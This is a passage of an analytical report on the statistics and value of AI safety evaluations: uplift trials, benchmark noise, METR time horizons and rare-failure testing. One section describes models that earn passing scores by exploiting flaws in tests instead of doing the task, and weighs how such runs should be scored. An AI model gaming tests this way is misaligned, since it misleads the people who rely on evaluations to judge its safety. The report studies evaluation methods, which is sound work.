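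Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a more recent trial, in which 20 novices had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous biological task. Ten used Beam, a model whose weights the company was about to publish, and ten used Kimi K3, a competing model with published weights. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

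Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion. It had no group with only internet access, so it could not measure uplift over the internet. The sample was also too small to rule out a worrying success rate. Even if none of ten people succeeds, the true rate could be as high as 26% (the one-sided 95% upper limit).

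Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 does suit the narrower question of whether publishing Beam adds to the danger from models that people can already download. The company treated the trial as one of several pieces of evidence and says it has started work on laboratory trials for more capable models.

A small trial does the most harm when people read a non-significant result as evidence of safety. In the illustration with forecast success rates, suppose the developer adds safeguards only if uplift is significantly above zero in a one-sided 5% test.

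| People per arm | EVSI if the developer acts on expected uplift | Value if it requires a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | −3.2 |
| 10 | 0.41 | −2.2 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 75 | 1.44 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 1.67 | 1.6 |

With ten participants per arm, measured uplift must exceed 29 points to be significant. It will usually fall short of that, leading the developer to drop safeguards it should have kept, so the developer would do better with no trial. With 75 per arm, requiring significance does little harm, because the threshold of about 10 points is close to the 8 points at which the developer should keep the safeguards anyway.

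Earlier trials of planning also produced non-significant results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, reports that an OpenAI study of 100 people found at most a mild, non-significant uplift from GPT-4. It also reports that an exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. The RAND exercise had only 15 teams, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026).

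Gupta and colleagues ran a far larger planning trial for Amazon before a model's release, with 527 participants divided among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. In each scenario, between 35 and 49 people planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. A similar number planned only without the model, and a similar number only with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

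The team decided in advance what would count as material uplift. An improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, equal at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appear both when people wrote new plans with the model and when they revised old ones. Only the radiological scenario met this standard. Amazon responded by adding training data and updating its content filter, and a retest no longer showed material uplift.

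This trial did change an action. But the rule makes uplift hard to detect, because an improvement must pass several tests at once and most groups have fewer than 50 people. The model could still have given useful help in the scenarios that did not meet the standard. A rule based on expected uplift would be more sensitive.

### A more realistic task or more participants

The choice of task can matter more than the number of people. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for some problems. Ten novices had no scientific training and alternated between working with and without AI models over two months. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and they worked either with the models or without them.

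Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4. The effect was clear with far fewer people than in the Active Site trial, partly because the ten novices each answered many questions. Repeated answers reduce noise from the choice of question, but we learn less from them about how the effect varies between people than we would from the same number of answers from different people.

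AI access increased success by about 12 points on computer tasks with mid-2025 models, but not measurably in the laboratory. If a developer had used the computer study to predict laboratory uplift, the error would have been about as large as the whole uncertainty in the illustration's prior, and recruiting more people for the same computer tasks would not have reduced that error.

Laboratory trials have such biases too. Participants may use the models badly. In the Active Site trial, 40% of those with AI access never uploaded an image, although photographs can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that a novice who showed little uplift today might succeed after six months of learning to use AI. Another warned that finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule out uplift on others. Participants in the control group may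 also cheat by using AI, which makes uplift look smaller, though only four of the 76 people in Active Site's internet group reported doing so.

Suppose the developer's uncertainty about the difference between uplift in a trial and uplift in real use has a standard deviation of 10 points. The EVSI of a trial with 75 people per arm then falls from 1.44 to 0.81. Doubling the trial adds 0.09 instead of 0.23, and the EVSI cannot exceed 1.00 with any number of participants. Giving participants more training and more time with the models would be a better use of money than recruiting more participants.

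### Measuring partial progress

A trial can also yield more information per person if it records how far each person gets. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI access helped people get further. These results are much more informative than a comparison of four successes with five.

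Choosing an outcome that about half the participants reach makes an effect easier to detect. With 76 people per arm, an odds ratio of 2 raises a 6.6% success rate to 12.3%, a difference of 1.2 standard errors. The same odds ratio raises a 50% rate to 66.7%, a difference of 2.1 standard errors. The trial would need about three times as many people to get evidence that strong from the rarer outcome.

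In the illustration, if a measure of progress were as informative as tripling the participants, it would raise the EVSI of 75 per arm from 1.44 to 1.76. But the developer cares about whether people complete the whole sequence, so it has to estimate how much an improvement in the early steps increases completion. If that estimate is uncertain by 5 points, the EVSI is only 1.46, barely higher than without the better measure. In the real trial, the AI group did better on most steps of one core task but slightly worse at finishing it, so the developer can't assume that improvement in the early steps leads to more completions.

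*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) suggests dividing the work into independent stages, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. Each participant then provides data on every stage, but the trial no longer directly measures whether anyone could do the whole job alone.

### Learning the base rate first

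The Active Site trial would have been easier to plan if its designers had known how often novices succeed with the internet alone. They had done some pilot testing, but Hong and colleagues suggest that larger pilots may be needed to estimate this base rate realistically.

Learning the base rate alone can also be valuable. Suppose a developer thinks the base rate is equally likely to be 12% or 6%, and that the model multiplies it by 2.25 in either case. Uplift is then 15 or 7.5 points, with an average of 11.25, so the developer adds safeguards by default. If it learned that the base rate was 6%, it would save 2.5 points by not adding them. The chance of that is a half, so learning the base rate is worth 1.25 points, almost as much as the whole trial with 75 per arm in the first illustration.

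A pilot with 50 people and no AI model would capture 0.47 of those points. The developer would drop the safeguards if three or fewer participants succeeded. A full trial's control group provides the same information, but only after the developer has paid for the trial. After a pilot, the developer can still choose an easier outcome, allow more weeks, or cancel the trial.

A base rate also stays useful longer than an uplift result, because a new AI model does not change what people can do without one. METR counts measuring the base rate among the main benefits of the Active Site trial, since experts had disagreed widely about novices' ability. It also reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat because of the result.

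### Adding another model

When most of the cost is fixed, adding a second model to the trial can be a better use of money than adding participants to test the first. METR says that adding a model is straightforward once a team has recruited people. At the assumed cost of $2,700 per participant, another 75 people using a second model would cost about $200,000. If the developer faces a separate decision about that model, with the same prior and stakes, the extra arm adds 1.44 points of value. Doubling both arms of the original trial would cost about $400,000 and add 0.23 points.

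Both models are compared with the same control group, so the extra arm costs little. An unusually weak control group would also make both models look dangerous, so with several models it makes sense to put more people in the control group than in each model's group. The extra arm is worth less if the models are so similar that a result for one nearly settles the decision about the other.

Adding a model later is harder because it requires new participants, as a researcher told Paskov and colleagues. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run before each release. If the risk required constant evidence, a trial could recruit continuously and give new participants the latest models. METR limits the proposal to releases that developers can at least partly reverse.

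### The case for studying ten people

Romero-Severson and colleagues reject the idea that uplift studies should aim for statistical power. They ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used the internet, and the other five also used OpenAI's o1 model. All ten had three days to complete a common procedure with bacteria, and experts helped them when they got stuck.

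On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. Chemical analysis confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without. Even the first-attempt difference, the largest of the three, would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if AI had no effect.

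The researchers think that people and circumstances vary too much for a hypothesis test to be useful, and that studies should record in detail how AI changes what people do. Their own observations support this. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that used voice and video, the model repeatedly told people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Volunteers found the voice and video distracting and mostly relied on text. o1's answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down. The researchers suggest that developers could reduce misuse by having models refuse to give specific instructions for operating laboratory equipment.

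A very small study can find common problems. If half of all users would run into a problem, the chance of seeing it at least once among five people is 97%. For a problem that affects one user in 20, the chance is only 23%. Small studies can be well worth their cost for deciding which safeguard to try, which instructions to give participants or what a larger trial should measure.

They are much less useful for deciding whether a model needs safeguards at all, because that decision depends on the size of the effect, and a mechanism that researchers have observed may add very little to the success rate. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from uplift studies. But Amazon added safeguards because its trial met a preset standard, and Anthropic used its trials when it chose protections for Claude Opus 4.

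Large trials can also record mechanisms. Hong and colleagues logged searches and conversations with the models, and found that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for one task but often incorrect details for another. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that, other things being equal, a larger study is more likely to capture important interactions. They recommend one or more large trials, perhaps run by a consortium, to find out where uplift occurs and turn those points into benchmarks for later models.

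Researchers can still run a ten-person pilot first, as long as they don't read too much into its success counts. With the prior from the illustration, a 40-point difference between two groups of five, like the one on the first attempt at Los Alamos, would raise the estimated uplift from 15 points to only 18.5.

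## Repeated runs and more tasks in capability evaluations

A capability evaluation gives an AI model a set of tasks and measures how many it completes. Unlike an uplift experiment, it can grow in two ways, because the team can add tasks or run the model again on existing ones. A repeat run is usually much cheaper than a new task, but the team learns less from it, because a task that is unusually hard for the model stays hard however often the model attempts it.

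### Task noise and run noise

Let pᵢ be the probability that the model succeeds on a single run of task i. The result of one run is 1 or 0, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This variance is 0.25 if the model succeeds half the time, and zero if it always succeeds or always fails. Averaging R runs divides the variance by R.

The tasks are themselves a sample from the wider class of tasks that the team cares about, and a different sample would have had different values of pᵢ. Write σ_t² for the between-task variance, which is the variance of pᵢ from task to task, and σ_r² for the run variance, which is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The result on one randomly chosen task has variance σ_t² + σ_r²/R. The score averages N such tasks, so its variance is

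(σ_t² + σ_r²/R) / N.

Adding tasks reduces both parts of the noise, while adding runs reduces only the second.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and sometimes succeeds at the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the last third, the run variance is 0.25/3 = 0.083. The between-task variance, which comes from the other two thirds, is 0.167. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the score is 5.0 percentage points with one run per task, 4.2 with the six runs that METR uses, and 4.1 with unlimited runs.

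When each run either passes or fails, the two variances add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the model's average success rate. A team that runs each task once can therefore calculate the total noise from the score alone, but it needs at least two runs per task to find out how much comes from each source.

### A score near the threshold

To value an evaluation, an analyst can use the earlier formula for EVSI with this variance in place of σ²/n. The preposterior standard deviation becomes

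s_n = s² / √(s² + (σ_t² + σ_r²/R)/N).

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to add safeguards to a model before releasing it. Adding them gains $1 million for each percentage point by which the model's success rate on a certain class of cyberattack tasks exceeds 50%, and loses $1 million for each point below. Based on earlier models, the developer expects a success rate of 47%, with a standard deviation of 6 points, so the default action is to release without the safeguards. The between-task variance is 0.19 and the run variance is 0.06.

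| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error (points) | EVSI ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 7.1 | 489 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 | 715 |
| 100 | 5 | 4.5 | 778 |
| 100 | no limit | 4.4 | 795 |
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 | 900 |
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 | 1,055 |
| Perfect information | | 0 | 1,187 |

If an evaluation starts with 100 tasks run once each, 400 more runs on the same tasks add $63,000 of value, while 100 runs on new tasks add $185,000. When the number of tasks is fixed, between-task variance acts like the shared bias discussed earlier. More runs cannot reduce it, so it limits the value they can add. In this example, 100 tasks with unlimited runs are worth no more than about 132 tasks with one run each.

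### The best number of runs per task

New tasks cost more than runs, because someone has to write each one, check that it is solvable and make sure that the scoring works. If a task costs c_t and a run costs c_r, the evaluation costs N(c_t + R·c_r). Multiplying this by the variance of the score cancels N and leaves

σ_t²·c_t + σ_r²·c_r + R·σ_t²·c_r + σ_r²·c_t/R.

For any given budget, the best R is the one that makes this product smallest. Only the last two terms depend on R. One grows with R and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

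R = √(σ_r²·c_t / (σ_t²·c_r)).

The stakes and the prior do not appear in this formula. They affect how much the developer should spend in total, but not how to divide the money between tasks and runs.

If a task costs $4,000 and a run costs $50, the best number of runs per task in the example is √(0.06 × 4,000 / (0.19 × 50)), or about five. The developer should then buy about 74 tasks, for an ENGS of $374,000. The best design with one run per task has 80 tasks and an ENGS of $321,000. The exact number of runs per task matters little, because any number from three to ten gives a variance within 3% of the lowest possible for the same budget.

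If new tasks cost nothing, the best design under the formula is one run on each of as many tasks as possible. This applies when a team has a large benchmark but can afford to run only part of it. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues) compares two ways to divide 400 runs when the between-task variance is five times the run variance. The standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks and four runs each than with ten tasks and 40 runs each. Once the team has used every available task, more runs per task are the only way to reduce the noise.

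The same paper recommends a standard error formula that treats all the runs as independent, so it misses this difference. At an average score of 50%, the formula gives 2.5 points for both designs, but the correct standard errors are 4.7 points for the 100 tasks and 14.5 for the ten.

### How much repetition gains on one benchmark

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both variances for 16 models. They took the 100 most recent free problems from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles, and dropped one because of missing data. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of two prompts, for 15,840 runs in all. They used LeetCode's own tests to check whether each program passed.

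Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by at most 14% for the median model, and by 23% for the model whose results varied most between runs. For the median model, 99 problems with unlimited runs are about as informative as 133 problems with one run each. Repetition helps so little because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

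Zhou and colleagues derive the same formula for the best number of runs per problem. With their variances, five runs are best when a problem costs about 88 times as much as a run, or 73 times if they pool the models differently. They write that repetition becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, but this allows for fractions of a run. A full second run of every problem is worthwhile only when a problem costs more than about seven times as much as a run.

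They also show that pooling all the runs as if they were independent is misleading. For GPT-4.1, pooling gives a 95% interval 8.6 points wide. The interval should be 18.2 points wide if the aim is to predict how the model would do on new problems of this kind. If the aim is to know its success rate on these 99 problems alone, between-task variance does not contribute, and the interval should be only 4.1 points wide.

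The developer's decision rule determines which of these intervals it needs. If a safety framework requires safeguards whenever a model's long-run score on a particular benchmark exceeds 50%, only run noise can cause the developer to misapply the rule. But the harm depends on what the model can do in the world, where attackers choose their own tasks. A developer that ignores between-task variance will therefore be too confident in its estimate of the danger, even if it applies the rule correctly.

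These estimates come from one benchmark and mostly from one temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature, 0.3. The run variance would probably be larger at a higher temperature or on a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty. They therefore recommend estimating the variances with a pilot of two or three runs per task. The pilot's estimates are rough, but they are good enough for choosing R, because R depends on the square root of the ratio. If the estimated ratio is wrong by a factor of two, R is wrong by a factor of only 1.4, which barely affects the precision.

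### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, studies the difference between two models' scores on the same tasks. He finds that run noise usually exceeds task noise in this difference, so averaging over repeated runs can make an evaluation much more sensitive. This seems to be the opposite of Zhou and colleagues' conclusion, but their variance ratio concerns the score of one model.

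The difference between the scores of models A and B has variance

(variance of pᵢᴬ − pᵢᴮ across tasks + (run variance of A + run variance of B)/R) / N.

If the same tasks are hard for both models, the difference between their success probabilities varies much less from task to task than either probability does. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores and leaves the difference almost unchanged. Run noise does not cancel, because luck on one model's run is independent of luck on the other's.

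If two models have the variances from the developer's example and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks, the task part of the variance is 2 × 0.19 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.038 and the run part is 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12. The table gives the standard error of the difference between their scores, in points, with 100 tasks per model.

| | One run per task | Five runs | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
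| Different tasks for each model | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Same tasks for both models | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Unlimited repetition reduces the standard error by only 13% when the two models are given different tasks, but by half when they are given the same tasks. At the earlier prices, the best number of runs per task then rises from five to about 11, with each further run costing $100 because both models have to make it.

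Wang reports a similar pattern for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two typical models are each run once, on different problems, their scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Giving both models the same problems or averaging over many runs reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Whether run noise or task noise is larger depends on temperature. Wang finds that run noise tends to exceed task noise at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, a range he considers more natural. On CRUXEval, a test of whether models understand code, run noise was larger than task noise at 0.8 but smaller at 0.2.

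A developer should therefore choose the number of runs according to the question. To find out whether a model exceeds a fixed level of danger, it should spend most of any extra money on adding tasks, unless they are very expensive. To find out whether a new model is more capable than its predecessor, or whether extra training has removed a dangerous skill, it should test both versions on the same tasks and run each task many times. Such a comparison can guide a release decision if the developer already knows from experience how much harm the older model does.

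### Coding agents

We might expect models that work as agents, taking many steps and using tools, to vary more from run to run, because an early choice can change every later step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The study tested three models, each with two sets of tools and two temperature settings, and ran all 500 problems ten times for each combination.

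The lowest and highest scores across the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the model and setting. Setting the temperature to 0, which should in theory make a model choose the same words every time, did not remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text. If the standard deviation of a single run's score is 1.5 points, the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 2.1 points from run noise alone, so a reported improvement of two or three points could easily be luck.

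These figures also allow a rough estimate of each model's variance split. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Multiplying the squared standard deviation by 500 gives a run variance of about 0.11, which is half of the total variance of 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the interval for new tasks by about 29%. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so run noise is about a quarter of its total variance. Its interval would narrow by 14%, the same as for the median model on LeetCode, so agents are not always noisier.

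All these calculations assume that luck on one task is independent of luck on the next. If a temporary fault made the model worse on every task in a run, adding tasks to that run would not average it out. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that such faults are uncommon. They ran 10 problem-solving strategies and 12 models 30 times each on six benchmarks, and effects shared by a whole run accounted for about 1% of the variance in results. About a quarter of the variance remained unexplained, and this would include chance variation on individual tasks.

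Even so, the best strategy on one benchmark beat its closest rival in only 77% of paired runs. If the scores are roughly normal, averaging five runs of each would identify the better strategy about 95% of the time.

Repeated runs also help measure the danger from attackers who can keep trying. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt but 52.9% at least once in five attempts. If attackers can recognise a success and failed attempts do them little harm, the second figure is the better measure of danger. Evaluators cannot estimate it from a single run per task, because a task that the model fails once may be impossible for it or merely difficult.

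### Stopping early

A team can also choose the number of runs as results come in. *Optimal stopping*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), introduces optstop, a free tool that stops testing when the estimate of a model's performance is precise enough or its uncertainty has stopped changing. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because the purpose of the test may be to find a single rare success. In trials on public benchmarks, it reduced the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% without affecting the scores, though AISI notes that the reduction would be smaller if the team had planned fewer runs. However, the precision target does not account for the decision. In the developer's example, if the model solved only 20% of the first 50 tasks, the 95% interval for its true success rate would still be about 18 points wide, but perfect information would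 be worth only about $1,000, less than the cost of one more task. If the score were close to 50%, further testing could be worthwhile even when the interval was narrow.

### Three successes in ten runs

Some dangerous-capability evaluations have very few tasks because each one is large. In a cyber range, for example, the model has to break into a simulated computer network through a long series of steps. If a model completes the whole attack in three of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on that network is 7% to 65%.

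Whether the team should pay for ten more runs depends on what the developer would do with the results. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, then after three successes in ten runs the success rate has a Beta(4, 8) distribution, with a mean of 33%. The beta-binomial formula then gives the value of ten more runs in points of success rate.

| Safeguards are worth adding if the success rate is above | Default action | EVPI (points) | EVSI of ten more runs (points) |
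|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | add | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | add | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 50% | do not add | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If any success justifies the safeguards, the three successes are enough, and more runs have no value for this decision. Wang makes a similar point about extremely hard tasks, saying that nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem. At a threshold of 50%, ten more runs are worth little because at least eight would have to succeed to change the decision, and the chance of that is about 2%.

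The analysis so far covers a single network. If success rates varied between networks as much as they varied between tasks in the developer's example, ten runs on one network would estimate the average success rate across networks with a standard error of 44 percentage points, compared with 16 for one run on each of ten networks. Running the same network ten times is the best use of the money only if building another network costs about 300 times as much as a run.

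When runs are long, evaluators must also choose between more runs and longer ones. AISI reports that some frontier evaluations need hundreds of millions of tokens (the units of text that models process), and that fixed token budgets can systematically underestimate what newer agents can do. If a model fails because it runs out of tokens, repeating the run with the same budget produces the same error, so evaluators can learn more from five runs that are long enough than from ten that are too short.

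### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is an example of how a shortage of suitable tasks can limit an evaluation. The time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. METR runs each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length.

METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap of almost 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. If a safety rule had applied to models with a horizon of more than 40 hours, a human working week, the estimate would not have clearly shown whether it covered this model.

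More runs would not have helped much. Cotra, of METR, explains that the suite had far fewer very long tasks than short or medium ones. Lee (2026) writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it cannot, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. That made it hard to set an upper limit on the model's ability. Tasks that a model nearly always completes reveal little about its horizon. With the kind of curve METR fits, about five runs on tasks with a 95% success rate provide as much information as one run on a task with a 50% success rate.

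The choice of tasks has affected past results. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. METR's confidence intervals for the rate of progress include this kind of uncertainty, since they cover the results that might come from an entirely new set of tasks.

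They do not include every source of error. In March, METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models solved more of the suite. Correcting one mistake in its curve fitting had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Cotra adds that METR more often had to guess how long the longest tasks would take a person. If those guesses were all a third too high, the horizons that depend on them would also be too high, however many tasks METR added.

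In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its next major update came on 20 November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results for public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

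Adding longer tasks was the right response to the wide intervals, which came mainly from a lack of hard tasks, but it is expensive. To measure the difficulty of a 40-hour task, METR has to pay at least one skilled person for a week, or several people if it averages their times. A high price per task justifies more runs on each one. With the variances from the GPT-5 example, METR's six runs per task are optimal if a task costs 72 times as much as a run.

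According to Newsroom America, models given the open-ended task of designing new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful. More tasks with answers that a computer can check would have made the old estimate more precise without revealing this weakness. If a developer's decision depends on whether a model can do research that requires judgement, a few open-ended tasks may be worth more than hundreds of coding problems.

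### When the scoring rule decides the result

A model sometimes gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. METR uses software and human reviewers to find such runs, and the reviewers then decide whether to change the score. The rule they use to decide can affect the result more than all the noise in the evaluation.

Suppose a model succeeds honestly in 40% of runs, cheats in 20% and fails in 40%. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% (40/80) if the team excludes the runs with cheating. The developer whose safeguards are worth adding above 50% would not add them at the first score, would add them at the second, and would be indifferent at the third. Further runs would make each score more precise but would not show which one to use.

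The right choice depends on what the model would have done without the flaw. It may have cheated because it could not do the task, or because cheating was quicker. To find out, the team can repair the affected tasks and run them again. If the developer thinks the true score is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%, learning it is worth 2.5 points on average, or $2.5 million in the example, while more runs of the unrepaired tasks would be worth nothing.

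## Testing for rare failures

Some tests check for a failure that an acceptable model should almost never produce, such as deleting a user's files or helping someone make a weapon. Most of these tests find no failures, and the developer has to decide how many clean runs are enough. Even very rare failures matter in a popular product, because a model that fails once in a million requests will fail about once a day if it handles a million requests a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

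As in the earlier release problem, the model is unsafe with probability π = 0.1, releasing an unsafe model loses D, and withholding a safe one loses W = 1. Suppose that an unsafe model fails each run independently with probability p = 0.01 and that a safe model never fails. (These numbers are invented.) A single failure then proves that the model is unsafe, but an unsafe model still passes all n runs with probability (1 − p)^n.

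### One test, two default actions

If D = 5, the default is to release. Clean runs only strengthen the case for that. Any failure reverses it and saves the developer D, so the value of the test is the loss from an unsafe model times the chance of catching one:

EVSI = πD(1 − (1 − p)^n).

If D = 100, the default is to withhold, so a failure changes nothing and only a clean record can change the decision. Releasing after n clean runs gains W if the model is safe and loses D if it is unsafe but passed, so

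EVSI = (1 − π)W − πD(1 − p)^n,

or zero if that is negative.

| Runs | Chance an unsafe model passes | EVSI if D = 5 | EVSI if D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.048 | 0 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.317 | 0 |
| 200 | 13% | 0.433 | 0 |
| 240 | 9.0% | 0.455 | 0.004 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 0.475 | 0.410 |
| 459 | 1.0% | 0.495 | 0.801 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| Perfect information | 0 | 0.500 | 0.900 |

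At D = 5, the first run could produce a failure, which would change the decision, so that run is worth 0.005. Each further run is worth 1% less than the one before. At D = 100, the developer needs strong evidence of safety, and one clean run reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by only 1%, so the first 239 runs are worth nothing. This is an extreme case of the flat start that Radner and Stiglitz described.

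Suppose each run costs 0.001. At D = 5, the best test has 161 runs and a net gain of 0.240, but a test of ten runs still has a net gain of 0.038. At D = 100, the best test has 459 runs and a net gain of 0.342, and any test with fewer than 277 runs loses money. A team at D = 100 whose budget ran out after 200 clean runs would have spent 0.2 on results that could not affect the decision.

Both figures assume that the team completes every run. The team can instead stop at the first failure, because later runs wouldn't change the decision. Stopping early reduces the average length of the 459-run test to about 423 runs.

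### How many clean runs to require

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a minimum number of clean runs from the stakes. (A red team tries to make a model misbehave so that the developer learns of its flaws before the public does.) Let L be the loss ratio D/W and O₀ the prior odds that the model is unsafe, π/(1 − π). Releasing is the better choice once the odds are no higher than 1/L, so the clean record must multiply the prior odds by at most

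τ = 1/(L·O₀).

In the release problem with D = 100, L is 100 and O₀ is 1/9, so τ is 0.09. The value of 0.99^n first falls below 0.09 at n = 240, as in the table.

In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts with even odds that the model is safe, so τ is 0.01. The next table compares Kaur's results with the number of runs the regulator would need if safe models never failed.

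| Failure rate of an unsafe model | Clean runs needed, according to Kaur | Clean runs needed if safe models never fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 46,050 |

Kaur's numbers are about twice as large because that calculation assumes the acceptable model also fails, at half the rate of the unsafe one. If an unsafe model fails 1% of runs and a safe one never fails, each clean run multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.99. If an acceptable model fails 0.5% of runs, each clean run multiplies those odds by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. Each clean run then reduces the odds by about half as much, so the regulator needs about twice as many runs. In general, if the acceptable model's failure rate is r times the unsafe model's, the number of runs rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − r).

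The minimum number of runs depends far more on the failure rate than on the stakes. In the release problem, making D ten times larger adds only 229 runs to the minimum, while making failures ten times rarer multiplies it by ten.

The rule gives the smallest number of runs at which a clean record can change the decision. Smaller tests have no value. If safe models never fail, a test with 459 runs is worth only 0.004 to Kaur's regulator, compared with 0.5 for perfect information. The best size is larger and depends on the price of a run, which the rule leaves out.

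### Safe models that sometimes fail

The bigger problem with requiring 915 clean runs is that the regulator would reject nearly every acceptable model. An acceptable model that fails 0.5% of the time would have only a 1% chance of completing all 915 runs without a failure.

Even acceptable models sometimes fail. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small models that their developers had trained to be safe. When each model answered each request once, between 0.3% and 17% of the requests produced a harmful answer, depending on the model. After 10,000 answers to each request, between 18% and 99.5% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. A developer who treats a single failure as proof of danger could therefore reject any model by testing it for long enough.

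The solution is to allow a few failures. In the release problem with D = 100, suppose safe models fail 0.5% of runs and unsafe ones 1%. If the developer releases only after zero failures, no test of any size is worth more than about 0.02. With 915 runs, the best rule is to release after three failures or fewer, which makes the test worth 0.11. With 3,000 runs, the best rule allows up to 18 failures, and the test is worth about 0.61. The 3,000-run test is worth less than the 459-run test, despite using over six times as many runs, because the developer now has to distinguish two similar failure rates.

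If the default is to release, small tests also lose most of their value. At D = 5, the first run is worth 0.0005 instead of 0.005, because a failure on that run is now only weak evidence of danger. Kaur notes that one failure in a long test can even be evidence of safety, if we would expect an unsafe model to fail more often.

### Failures rarer than one in a thousand

The rarer a failure is, the cheaper each run must be for testing to be worthwhile. If safe models never fail and D = 100, a test is worth running only if each run costs less than about 0.18 × p × W, where p is the chance that an unsafe model fails in a run and W is the cost of withholding a safe model. If W is $100 million, the limit is about $180,000 per run when unsafe models fail once in 100 runs, and $1,800 when they fail once in 10,000.

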